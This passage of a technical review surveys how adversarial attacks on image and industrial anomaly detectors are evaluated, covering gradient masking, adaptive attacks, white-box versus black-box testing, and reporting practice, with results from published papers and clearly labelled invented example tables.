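The last three rows show weaker results. Within the anomalous videos of TAD, a set of traffic footage, FrameShield ranks frames no better than chance even before an attack. Its 85.1% on the whole set must therefore come mostly from telling anomalous videos apart from normal ones. The performance it keeps under attack mostly reflects that ability, and much less the ability to find the moment of the crash.

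### Whether white-box resistance carries over

Nafez and colleagues argue that models that resist white-box attacks often resist weaker black-box attacks too, and they present the NES and Bandit results as confirmation. In theory the argument is even stronger, because a white-box attacker allowed to make the same changes can always run the black-box attack instead.

However, an experiment in the same paper shows that PGD is not always the best white-box attack. The undefended detector had an AUROC of 55.7% on the anomalous TAD videos. PGD reduced this to 0.4% when aimed at the individual frames, but only to 45.4% when aimed at the score of the whole video, for the same reason that adversarial training with whole-video labels had failed. In both cases the attacker had full knowledge and used 1,000 steps.

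Tests on image classifiers generally support the idea that resistance to white-box attacks carries over to black-box attacks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 14 black-box attacks against nine defended classifiers. On three of these classifiers, which differed mainly in size, AutoAttack succeeded 43% to 51% of the time. Square, a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes, succeeded 15% to 21% of the time, and the other 13 black-box attacks each succeeded less than 5% of the time.

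One defence that broke the pattern combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. It ranked second of the nine against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks worked better on it than on classifiers with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this happened because the attackers' surrogates, which were ordinary models, resembled the defence's ordinary half. A defence that ranks above another against white-box attacks can therefore be less safe from a black-box attacker.

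Attack success also depended on the surrogate model. Against one of the most robust classifiers, a transfer attack called GHOST succeeded 0.5% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.2% of the time with an adversarially trained one. A tester who uses only ordinary surrogates can underestimate the black-box threat to a defended model.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, found that adversarial training may improve resistance to verdict-only attacks much less than to white-box ones. This is consistent with the theory, because an undefended model usually resists verdict-only attacks better to begin with, so training can add less resistance to these attacks and still leave the model safer from them than from white-box ones.

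### Gradient masking and its signs

A white-box attack can also fail because the defence makes the gradient unusable, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Some of the seven contained steps with no usable gradient, as decision trees do. Others added randomness, or chained so many calculations together that the gradient vanished or exploded.

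A defence can block a gradient attack without changing any of the detector's verdicts. Suppose a detector computes a number z, flags the input if z is above 0, and reports the score 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An anomaly with z = 1 scores 0.73, and the slope there is about 0.2, which is large enough for a gradient attack to use. If the designer multiplies z by 100 before computing the score, the verdict on every input stays the same, so the detector is exactly as easy to evade as before. But the anomaly's score is now so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1 and the slope to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow.

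NES would fail here too, because it compares the scores of two nearby inputs and both are 1. An attacker who crafted the change on a surrogate model, or searched for the boundary using verdicts, could still succeed. NES and Bandit estimate the same slope that PGD computes, so they are a limited check on a white-box result. For example, the SVM that Zhang and colleagues tested withstood NES but almost never withstood HopSkipJump, which uses only verdicts.

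Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one, probably because the iterated attack got stuck.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit still fails on some inputs, although it could replace the input entirely.
- Random sampling finds successful changes where the gradient attack found none.

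*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds a sixth, a large drop in accuracy when the tester switches to a stronger attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also states that an attack's success should rise with the number of iterations.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) cites an early case of the first sign, in which an adversarially trained network made slightly more errors on transferred inputs than on white-box ones.

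### What the signs say about FrameShield

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) is a useful comparison because it reports all five checks for an image classifier. Its figures are accuracies, while FrameShield's are AUROCs on TAD.

| Check | Image classifier | FrameShield |
|---|---|---|
| White-box beats black-box | 43.7% under PGD, 59.2% under transfer | 77.2% under PGD, 83.5% under Bandit |
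| Many steps beat one | 43.7% after 20 steps, 76.3% after one | No one-step attack |
| Damage rises with the limit | 43.7%, 10.7%, 0.5% and 0% as the limit doubles | 79.6%, 78.4% and 65.8% as the L2 limit doubles |
| An unlimited attack always succeeds | 0% | Not tested |
| Random sampling finds nothing new | Nothing in 100 samples per image | Not tested |

FrameShield passes the two checks that its results cover. PGD did more damage than either black-box attack on all three benchmarks, and larger limits did more damage than smaller ones. Its training method is also reassuring, because it uses a ten-step attack, and Athalye and colleagues judged that adversarial training with an iterated attack does not cause masking. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the adversarially trained networks that showed masking had trained against one-step attacks with a large limit.

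On UCF-Crime, PGD lowered the AUROC by 1.5 points and Bandit lowered it by 0.9. Bandit, a black-box attack, used only a rough estimate of the gradient, yet it did 60% as much damage as PGD, which used the exact gradient and 1,000 steps. This suggests that PGD was a weak white-box attack, and A³ confirmed it by lowering the AUROC by 8.7 points. On MSAD, Bandit did 37% as much damage as PGD, and the best attack did twice as much as PGD. On TAD, Bandit did 20% as much damage as PGD, and the best attack did 1.5 times as much. Three benchmarks can't establish a rule, but on these three, the closer Bandit came to matching PGD, the further PGD fell short of the best attack.

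The L2 results also suggest that PGD under the L∞ limit failed to find the most damaging changes allowed. For a single frame, the L∞ limit of 0.5/255 allows a total L2 change of up to 0.76, about three times the largest L2 limit in the test. Yet the L2 attack did more damage on all three benchmarks where the designers ran it. It may instead have exposed a real weakness to changes concentrated on a few pixels, which the L∞ limit forbids.

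FrameShield's results don't look like severe gradient masking, since its AUROC stays above 71% under every L∞ attack. But the paper doesn't state how many queries the NES and Bandit attacks used, so those tests can't show how well a black-box attacker would do with many queries. AutoAttack includes Square, whose result alone would have been more informative because Square doesn't estimate a gradient, but the paper gives only the combined AutoAttack figure.

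Passing all the checks would not have proved robustness either. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes four defences that showed no sign of gradient masking but were still less robust than earlier tests had suggested. Those tests overestimated robustness because one part of the loss dominated the gradient and led the attack in a poor direction.

### A closer match between attacks in PatchGuard

An earlier detector from the same university held up better when its designers changed the attack. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for industrial and medical images on normal pictures and artificial defects, again with ten-step PGD but with a limit of 8/255. Its AUROC across eight datasets averaged 89.3% on clean images and 74.1% under 1,000-step PGD. Three older detectors with adversarial training averaged between 11% and 21% under the same attack, including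 RODEO, which had done far better in its own tests.

PatchGuard's designers also tried five other attacks on four of the datasets. The best of these lowered its AUROC by only 0.7 to 1.9 points more than PGD did, so PGD had already caused most of the drop that the other attacks could cause.

It still failed badly on pictures of capsules, where the AUROC rose from 71.8% before the attack to 79.6% after it, so an attacker would have done better by leaving the pictures unchanged. This can't be seen in the average over all 15 kinds of object. The paper also mentions a black-box attack and a one-step attack and refers to a table for the results, but the table lists neither.

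### Why a purifier failed and what replaced it

Adversarial training needs anomalies to train on, which is why FrameShield and PatchGuard make artificial ones. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) tried adversarial training with normal images only. On a dataset of industrial products, one leading detector trained this way reached an AUROC of 26.4% under attack, because the training had not protected its classification of anomalies.

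They also tried an existing defence for classifiers that cleans the input first. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images, adds some noise to the picture and then removes it, and the attacker's small perturbation disappears along with the noise. Unfortunately, so does the defect. On a leather sample the purifier erased the discoloured patch that the detector was supposed to find. The amount of noise made no decisive difference, as the average AUROC over 15 kinds of object shows:

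| Noise steps before the detector | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.2% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 89.6% | 42.4% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.2% |
| 300 | 63.0% | 49.6% |

With little noise the perturbation survives, and with more noise the defect goes too.

Their solution, AdvRAD, drops the separate detector and uses the diffusion model's own reconstruction error as the anomaly score. It adds noise to the image x and removes it in one step:

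noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

reconstruction = (noisy image − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a

The number a sets how much of the original image remains. If the model predicted the noise perfectly, the reconstruction would equal x. But the model has learned only from normal images, so it tends to replace a defect with normal material, and the difference between the reconstruction and the input raises the anomaly score. AdvRAD therefore detects defects through the same erasure that made the purifier fail. It averaged 93.9% on the same clean images and 81.1% under PGD with an L∞ limit of 2/255.

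### How the designers attacked AdvRAD

AdvRAD adds fresh random noise every time it runs, and randomness is a known cause of masking. Cao and colleagues therefore tried attacks designed to overcome it, and the results varied widely.

The first, BPDA, replaces steps that have no useful gradient with smooth approximations. It was weaker than plain PGD, leaving the AUROC at 88.3%. AdvRAD's steps already have gradients, so the approximation probably only made them less accurate. A tester who reported only BPDA would have overstated the robustness by seven points, even though BPDA could be called an adaptive attack.

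The second attack averages the gradient over 20 draws of the noise before each step. On another dataset, it lowered the average AUROC to 73.9%, compared with 81.3% under plain PGD. For pictures of cashews, AUROC fell from 72.4% to 51.2%, close to chance.

AutoAttack made the largest difference. On four kinds of object, AdvRAD averaged 99.5% on clean images, 96.9% under PGD, 80.1% under standard AutoAttack and 75.6% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The 21-point drop from PGD to the randomised version, which had the same limit, is a clear warning by the sixth sign. The randomised version normally leaves out Square and keeps only gradient attacks, so better use of the gradient probably explains most of the drop. AdvRAD still did far better than the undefended detectors, which had fallen almost to zero under PGD, but its headline figure of 81.1% is too high.

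A certificate of robustness covers every attack within a set limit, so it does not depend on the strength of the attacks tested. Cao and colleagues obtained one by averaging AdvRAD's score over many noisy copies of each image. For an L2 limit of 0.2, the certificate guarantees an AUROC of at least 98.2% for pictures of metal grids, 91.7% for toothbrushes and 66.7% for wood, but only 12.4% for bottles. The ordinary version of AdvRAD scored 97.5% on bottles under a PGD attack with the same limit. The noise needed for the certificate hides some defects, and the averaged detector scored only 66.5% on bottles before any attack.

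## Whether detectors that guard image classifiers must withstand full knowledge

Some anomaly detectors protect an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into classes. An attacker can alter a picture very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The detector tries to flag such pictures, or any picture unlike the classifier's training data. To succeed, the attacker has to fool both models with the same change.

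In most of the earlier experiments, the attacker had only one model to learn about. When a detector guards a classifier, an attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Researchers disagree about whether the detector only needs to stop this attacker or must also withstand one who knows it fully.

### Ten detectors at three levels

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and defined three attackers:

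- The zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but does not know that a detector exists.
- The limited-knowledge attacker also knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's parameters as well.

Later papers often kept these levels but changed the names. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) call the zero-knowledge attacker "grey-box" and the limited-knowledge attacker "black-box", so their black-box attacker knows more about the defence than their grey-box one. Both would be grey-box under NIST's definitions.

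For the zero-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. One that uses the classifier's inner layers had caught 99% of simpler attacks, but it caught 81% of these and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary pictures.

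Another detector worked on MNIST digits because the images' border pixels happen to be almost always zero, and typical attacks changed those pixels. On photographs, which have no such border, the detector found no difference between altered and normal pictures.

The perfect-knowledge attacker needs a single function that covers both models. For one detector, Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the classifier's ten:

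score of the eleventh class = (detector output + 1) · (highest score among the ten classes)

A positive detector output means "adversarial". If the highest class score is 8 and the detector outputs 0.5, the eleventh class scores 12 and becomes the model's prediction. If the detector outputs −0.5, the eleventh class scores 4 and the prediction doesn't change. To succeed, an ordinary attack on this eleven-class model therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

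The table shows how much larger the attacker's average change (L2) had to be once the detector was in place:

| Detector and data | Caught at zero knowledge | Change needed without detector | Change needed at perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers, photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
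| Dropout, digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout, photographs | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

The attack succeeded every time against the first two detectors and 98% of the time against the dropout detector, which runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers vary. To fool the dropout detector on photographs, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

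The first white-box attack on dropout failed, and 60% of the altered pictures were still detected. The measure of variation changed too unevenly for the attack to balance it against the other goals. A second attack succeeded by sampling several versions of the randomised classifier and looking for a change that fooled all of them. Dropout would have looked fairly robust to an attacker with full knowledge if only the first attack had been tried.

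Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. In the limited-knowledge tests, the attacker trained a similar detector on separate data and designed attacks against it. Of these attacks, 98% also fooled the original extra-class detector, with image changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Another detector estimates how close an image's internal representation is to those of the training images. On digits, an attacker with 5% of the training data evaded it with changes no larger than those an attacker with full knowledge needed.

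Carlini and Wagner regard the limited-knowledge test as informative only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. They reason that if an attacker unaware of the detector succeeds, one who knows more can too, and that if an attacker with full knowledge fails, one who knows less will also fail. This holds for the best possible attacks, but several white-box attacks in earlier sections did worse than attacks that used less knowledge.

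### The case for requiring it

Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers must show that an attacker who knows the defence cannot evade it. One reason is that secrets leak. Their limited-knowledge results strengthen the argument, because the attacker needed to know only the general idea of the detector, which designers usually publish.

This kind of test requires an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one the tester builds after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it. If the designer then changes the defence, the tester has to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which designers should not use for tuning.

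A poor adaptive attack can still give misleading results, as the first attempt on dropout did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that such attacks cannot be automated.

There is also a theoretical reason to distrust strong claims. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for changes half as large. Suppose that a classifier and its detector together withstand every change up to size 2, so that within this distance of a normal picture, every altered version is either flagged or classified correctly. An attacker changes a picture of a cat by 1. The defender can then classify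 it as follows:

1. Search all pictures within a distance of 1 from the altered one for any that the detector passes. There is at least one, the original cat, provided that the detector passes normal pictures.
2. Use the class of whichever picture the search finds. It lies within 1 of the altered picture and so within 2 of the original, which means that the system classifies it correctly.

There are far too many pictures to run this search in practice. But Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors and found that for 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. This makes weak testing a more likely explanation than a breakthrough, though it does not prove the claims false.

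Recent papers mostly accept that detectors must withstand an attacker with full knowledge. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both models, and *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also include attacks that take the detector into account. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) recommends that evaluators attack each detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector does not appear strong only because the attack was weak.

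### The case against it

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that attackers may know the classifier but would need a well-placed insider to learn the detector's parameters and threshold. The best type of classifier for a task is often common knowledge, and an attacker can train a good surrogate from public data or by querying the classifier and recording its outputs. Detectors, however, have many possible designs and no standard one. Organisations have other protections against insiders, such as limiting who knows what and watching for suspicious behaviour, and an evaluation should include those too.

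They also doubt that any detector could meet the requirement, since the defender knows nothing about an attacker who knows everything about the defence. Tramèr's later proof gives this doubt some support. If stopping a fully informed attacker is almost as hard as building a robust classifier, then every new detector would have to solve a problem that the field has failed to solve.

Instead, Miller and colleagues propose testing with an attacker who knows the classifier but not the detector. Several of their arguments for this are open to challenge:

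- They say that an attacker may have no way to query the detector, provided that the system does not answer "don't know" when it detects an attack. But they also call rejection essential for authentication, such as controlling entry to a building. A door that stays shut gives the attacker some information.
- They say that nobody has shown that attacks on a surrogate detector transfer well. Carlini and Wagner had reported transfer rates of 84% to 98% two years earlier. However, their surrogates were always of the same kind as the target, so an attacker who guesses the wrong kind might do much worse.
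- They suggest choosing a detector at random for each picture, so that even an insider cannot predict which one will be used. An attacker could respond by looking for a change that passes all of them, as the successful attack on dropout did with its random versions. Dropout still required much larger changes, so randomness can raise the attacker's costs without stopping the attack.

Miller and colleagues also object that the white-box requirement leaves out false alarms. This objection is unfair, because the 2017 paper's next recommendation is to report false alarms and give the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

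### Larger changes are easier to detect

A larger change to a picture is more likely to fool the classifier, but the detector is also more likely to flag it. Miller and colleagues therefore measure the effective success rate, the share of altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong and the detector passes. Suppose a small change fools the classifier 20% of the time and the detector flags 10% of those pictures. The effective success rate is then 18%. A medium change might fool the classifier 60% of the time, with half of those pictures flagged, for a rate of 30%. A large change might always fool the classifier, but with 95% of the pictures flagged, the rate falls to 5%.

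They found such a peak with ADA, their group's own detector, which looks for unusual activity in the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, the effective success rate peaked at about 13% for an attacker who did not know the detector and about 25% for one with full knowledge. Even when the white-box attack was at its most effective strength, ADA detected about three quarters of the misclassified pictures.

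This is good evidence that a detector can be useful without being perfect. It doesn't show that permission to make larger changes hurts an attacker, who can still make smaller ones. The peak is therefore the figure that matters, and it could be higher if the attacker chose the best strength for each picture. The detector's developers also designed the attack that produced the 25%, and the thirteen broken defences had passed their own developers' tests.

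Computing time is a weaker argument. Miller and colleagues note that crafting an attack on the classifier takes hundreds of times longer than checking a picture, and that crafting one that also evades the detector takes even longer. But the attack on the classifier took only 0.72 seconds per picture, which would hardly discourage someone who needs to get a single picture through.

*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) also reported partial protection from combining adversarial training with a detector. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the system either classified correctly or flagged 79.7% of pictures under ordinary PGD, but only 51.3% under an adaptive attack that also targeted the detector. The classifier alone got 22.6% and 28.9% right, respectively. The detector therefore added 57 percentage points under ordinary PGD and 22 under the adaptive attack.

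### Sixteen detectors that rarely reach the disputed test

Many detectors fail even against attackers who lack full knowledge. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that are added to an already trained classifier to flag inputs that differ from its training data. All the attacks targeted only the classifier.

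Under PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of about 5% or less, meaning they almost always rated attacked pictures as more normal than untouched ones. This probably happened because PGD can make a classifier extremely confident in its wrong answer, and many of these detectors treat high confidence as a sign of a normal picture.

Only two detectors showed partial resistance, and both use the Mahalanobis distance. The table compares their AUROC on ImageNet with that of a simple baseline, the classifier's own highest probability:

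| Detector | PGD | PGD on one patch | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (MDS) | 99.95% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (RMDS) | 95.2% | 51.0% | 73.3% | 65.1% |
| Highest probability | 4.1% | 22.2% | 70.5% | 60.8% |

MDS was almost perfect against PGD but no better than chance against DeepFool, under which no detector exceeded 65.5%. An evaluator who had tried only PGD, usually the stronger test, would have badly overrated MDS. (These figures are for a ResNet-50 classifier. The published results for a second ImageNet classifier, Swin-T, are identical to those for a different dataset, so they are probably a copying error.)

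Lorenz and colleagues recommend four levels of testing: strong attacks on the classifier, realistic models and datasets, a strategy against known countermeasures, and adaptive attacks. They ask every designer to complete at least the first level, but do not consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for this type of detector. They are fairly close to Miller's side, although most of the detectors they tested would fail by either side's standard.

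### What VoteAlign's tests cover

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, November 2026) reports some of the best results so far against an attacker who ignores the detector. VoteAlign guards CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. Three small networks score CLIP's internal features, and the detector averages their scores. It flags a picture only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separate linear SVM also flags it.

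VoteAlign caught between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks in five settings, including AutoAttack, and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best rival caught 95.6% of attacks in the main PGD test but 59.1% in the hardest of the five settings, where VoteAlign caught 99.48%. VoteAlign also worked on a second version of CLIP and on three other image datasets.

However, every attack targeted only the classifier, and Wan and Yang are careful to limit their conclusion to the attacks they tested. All the attacks used the same L∞ limit of 3/255, which was also the limit in training, so the results do not show whether VoteAlign catches attacks that use smaller changes. The test pictures had also appeared in earlier reports, so previous results on them may have influenced the design.

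There are reasons to expect VoteAlign's detection rate to be much lower under full knowledge. Its small networks and SVM have usable gradients, so a tester could attack them together with CLIP. The detector raises an alarm only when both parts agree, so the attacker needs to fool only one of them, and the SVM is a simple linear model. In the 2017 tests, detectors consisting of an additional neural network were the easiest to bypass. None of this proves that VoteAlign would fail, but no one can call it robust to an informed attacker until the attack has been run.

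### A detector that held on two datasets out of four

Rojas (2025) ran both kinds of test in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*. The detector adapts a method for finding defects in factory products. Ten small "student" networks learn to imitate a larger "teacher" network on normal pictures only. They imitate it badly on unfamiliar pictures, so their errors and their disagreements with each other serve as the anomaly score.

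The white-box attack uses PGD to pursue two goals at once:

maximise: classification loss − α · anomaly score

The attack focuses mostly on fooling the classifier when α is small and on evading the detector when α is large. Rojas tried 12 values of α from 0 to 10 and reported the highest success rate. This is a sensible precaution, because a tester who tried only one unsuitable value could conclude that a detector is robust when the attack was just badly balanced.

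The student–teacher detector largely withstood the attack on two of the four datasets, MNIST and SVHN. On MNIST, the attack also failed against the three other detectors. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student–teacher detector and almost always against the others. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its success rate was very high against every detector tested.

The SVHN result shows that a test with an unaware attacker can reveal little about how a detector will perform against an informed one. In that test, a Mahalanobis detector was only slightly worse than the student–teacher detector. Once the attacker knew the detectors, the student–teacher detector withstood about 80% of attacks and the Mahalanobis detector almost none. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was clearly the best against an unaware attacker, but an attacker with full knowledge defeated it there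 too.

Even the two successes may be partly due to a limited attack. It took only 20 steps from a single starting point, while FrameShield used 1,000. Rojas considered a longer attack impractical because trying all values of α already took about 100 seconds per picture, but a real attacker could easily spend an hour on one. The L∞ limit of 0.1 was also small for MNIST, where Zizzo and colleagues allowed 0.3. Finally, the detector was allowed to raise false alarms on 10% of normal pictures, and it would have missed more attacks under a stricter limit.

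### What each level allows an evaluator to claim

| What the attacker knew | If the attack succeeded | If the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier only | The detector is also unsafe against anyone who knows more | The detector stops these attacks, at the sizes tested, from people who do not take it into account |
| The classifier and the kind of detector | Keeping the parameters secret does not protect the detector | Attacks on the surrogates tried did not transfer, but a better surrogate might work |
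| Everything | The detector depends at least partly on secrecy, and the evasion rate and size of change show how much protection is left | The detector withstood the best attack that the evaluator could find |

Miller and colleagues are right that a detector can be worth using even if a fully informed attacker sometimes evades it. That is a reason to lower the pass mark, but the evaluator still has to run the white-box test, because only comparing its result with the result against a less informed attacker shows how much the detector depends on secrecy. If an attacker learned how ADA works, the measured risk would roughly double, from 13% to 25%. If an attacker learned how the Mahalanobis detector works, it would lose nearly all its protection on SVHN.

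## How to design and report an evaluation across levels of knowledge

A comparison across levels of knowledge is informative only if the attacker's knowledge is the only thing that changes between tests. In several of the experiments above, something else changed too. Hadji ranked white-box attacks at four times the limit used for black-box ones, Zhang and colleagues mixed two kinds of limit, and one table in the car study probably uses the wrong starting recall. An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by fixing the attacker's access, the test data and the statistics before running any attack.

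### Describing the attacker's access

The evaluator should start with a table that has one row for each thing the attacker might know or be able to do, because a plant operator cannot tell from a label such as "grey-box" whether the test covers the attackers the plant faces.

*Baiting AI* (2026), a study of detectors in industrial plants, lists what its grey-box attacker knows and can do. The attacker knows which families of detector are in use and how they prepare their data, but not their weights, training data or thresholds. It can't see the detector's scores and receives at most one noisy alert signal per second. It has recordings of a related process in normal operation, and the list states how many channels it can affect. An operator can compare each item with a real plant.

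*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives a shorter list of assumptions to state: the level of knowledge, the number of queries, the computing resources and the time allowed. The last three are useful additions to the usual tuple. But the level of knowledge is again black-, grey- or white-box, so the list alone doesn't specify what a grey-box attacker knows. It also omits the inputs that the attacker can alter. This omission matters more for a plant, where the attacker may control four sensors out of 80, than for a language model, where the attacker usually writes the text.

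An evaluation report should also define "adaptive". *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) uses the word only for attackers who change their attack in response to earlier answers, and assumes that every attacker knows the defences. Most of the papers discussed here use it for an attack designed against a particular defence.

### Nesting the levels

Levels are nested if each attacker has everything the previous one had, plus something more. The difference in the detector's recall between two levels then measures how much the added item helps the attacker.

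*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) keeps the attacker's goal and permitted changes fixed as the attacker's knowledge grows. One attacker knows the detector's signatures (patterns that identify known malware), another knows its machine-learning model, and a third knows both. Only comparisons with the third attacker show the effect of added knowledge, because each of the first two knows something the other doesn't. The same is true of the two grey-box attackers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), where one knows the model but not the data and the other the reverse. Such tests are still useful, as long as the evaluator doesn't rank the two attackers by knowledge.

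In a hypothetical example, an autoencoder monitors a pumping station. An attacker injects valve commands that raise the pressure dangerously and alters them to avoid detection.

| Access (invented example) | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal recordings | 10 days from a similar station | Also the detector's training data | As grey-box |
| Features and scaling | Known | Known | Known |
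| Architecture and training method | Unknown | Known | Known |
| Parameters and threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Answers from the live detector | Alarm or no alarm, 10 tries per anomaly | Same | Same |
| Commands the attacker can alter | 4 of 30 | Same 4 | Same 4 |
| Largest change to a command | 0.1 of its range | Same | Same |

The grey-box attacker here gains both the training data and the architecture, so the test can't show how much each contributes. Separating their effects would require a fourth level of knowledge.

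The attacks should also be nested, so that the results of every black-box attack count at the white-box level too. The attacker can leave an anomaly unaltered, which matters when an attack makes anomalies easier to detect, as partial replay did in the water plants.

### Keeping the test the same

The evaluator should use the same anomalies, trained detector and threshold at every level. Retraining the detector between levels would change its parameters, and some of the difference in recall would come from the retraining. The evaluator should also measure clean recall in the same run as the attacks, on the same anomalies, so that the baseline is clear.

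Altered inputs must still be anomalies. In the pumping station, a simulator can check whether the altered commands still raise the pressure to a dangerous level. If they don't, the evaluator should count the attack as failed and use the detector's output on the original anomaly, rather than remove the case, because removing harmless cases would leave a different set of anomalies for each attack. Building the check into the attack is better still, because a search without it may stop at a harmless result when it could have found a harmful one.

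### Tuning every attack

Different attacks may need different numbers of steps for comparable effort. *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses only ten steps of projected gradient descent, because longer runs tend to overfit to the surrogate models and transfer less well. White-box attacks usually need more. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that white-box attacks on images generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the dataset, while black-box attacks may take more than 100,000 queries. It suggests doubling the number of steps to check whether the success rate rises, which would mean the attack had not converged.

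Other attack settings matter as much. At the smallest perturbation limit in *RAID*, a step size of 0.01 lowered the detectors' AUROC by 64.8% on average, while 0.05 lowered it by only 40.1%. A fair procedure gives each attack the same number of candidate settings, picks the best on a separate set of anomalies, and then runs the attack until it stops improving. *RAID* chose its settings by how well they worked against the target detectors, which gave its black-box attacker a little feedback from models it was supposed not to know.

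The choice of implementation can also weaken an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared implementations of one standard gradient attack by how close each came to the best result of any attack tested. One library's version scored 90.9% and another's 26%. An evaluator can catch a faulty version by first running it on an undefended detector, where it ought to succeed.

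The published report should include each setting and the reason for it. *QShield* (2026) does this in a table, which lists, for example, 500 queries for its basic test, a tenth of the standard number, and 5,000 for its adaptive test.

### Taking the worst case for each anomaly

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting the most successful attack for each input, which is the joint recall described earlier. Otherwise two detectors can each look better under a different attack, and the reader cannot tell which is safer. The attacks have to differ in kind, such as a gradient attack, a verdict-only attack and a transfer attack, because these can fail for different reasons. Using two versions of gradient descent adds little.

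An attacker with a copy of the detector can try every attack in private and use the one that works, but an attacker below the white-box level who sees no verdicts has to choose blindly. The worst case across attacks overstates what this second attacker can achieve, so the evaluator should also report each attack separately.

Here are invented results for the pumping station, with 200 anomalies and a limit of 0.1. The level is the lowest level of knowledge at which the attack is possible. Live queries and alarms are medians per anomaly.

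| Attack (invented numbers) | Level | Recall (95% interval) | Harmless results | Median change (L∞) | Live queries / alarms | Seconds per anomaly | Crashed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% (74–85%) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Search towards a normal recording | Black-box | 52% (45–59%) | 31 | 0.09 | 6 / 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Transfer, similar station's data | Black-box | 48% (41–55%) | 12 | 0.08 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
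| Transfer, detector's training data | Grey-box | 39% (33–46%) | 9 | 0.08 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient search | White-box | 35% (29–42%) | 14 | 0.06 | 0 / 0 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Verdict-only search on a copy | White-box | 29% (23–36%) | 11 | 0.07 | 0 / 0 | 45 | 0 |

| Worst case per anomaly (invented numbers) | Attacks included | Anomalies flagged | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 2 | 82 of 200 | 41% (34–48%) |
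| Grey-box | 3 | 60 of 200 | 30% (24–37%) |
| White-box | 5 | 28 of 200 | 14% (10–19%) |

The detector also flagged 50 of 5,000 normal inputs, a false-alarm rate of 1.0%.

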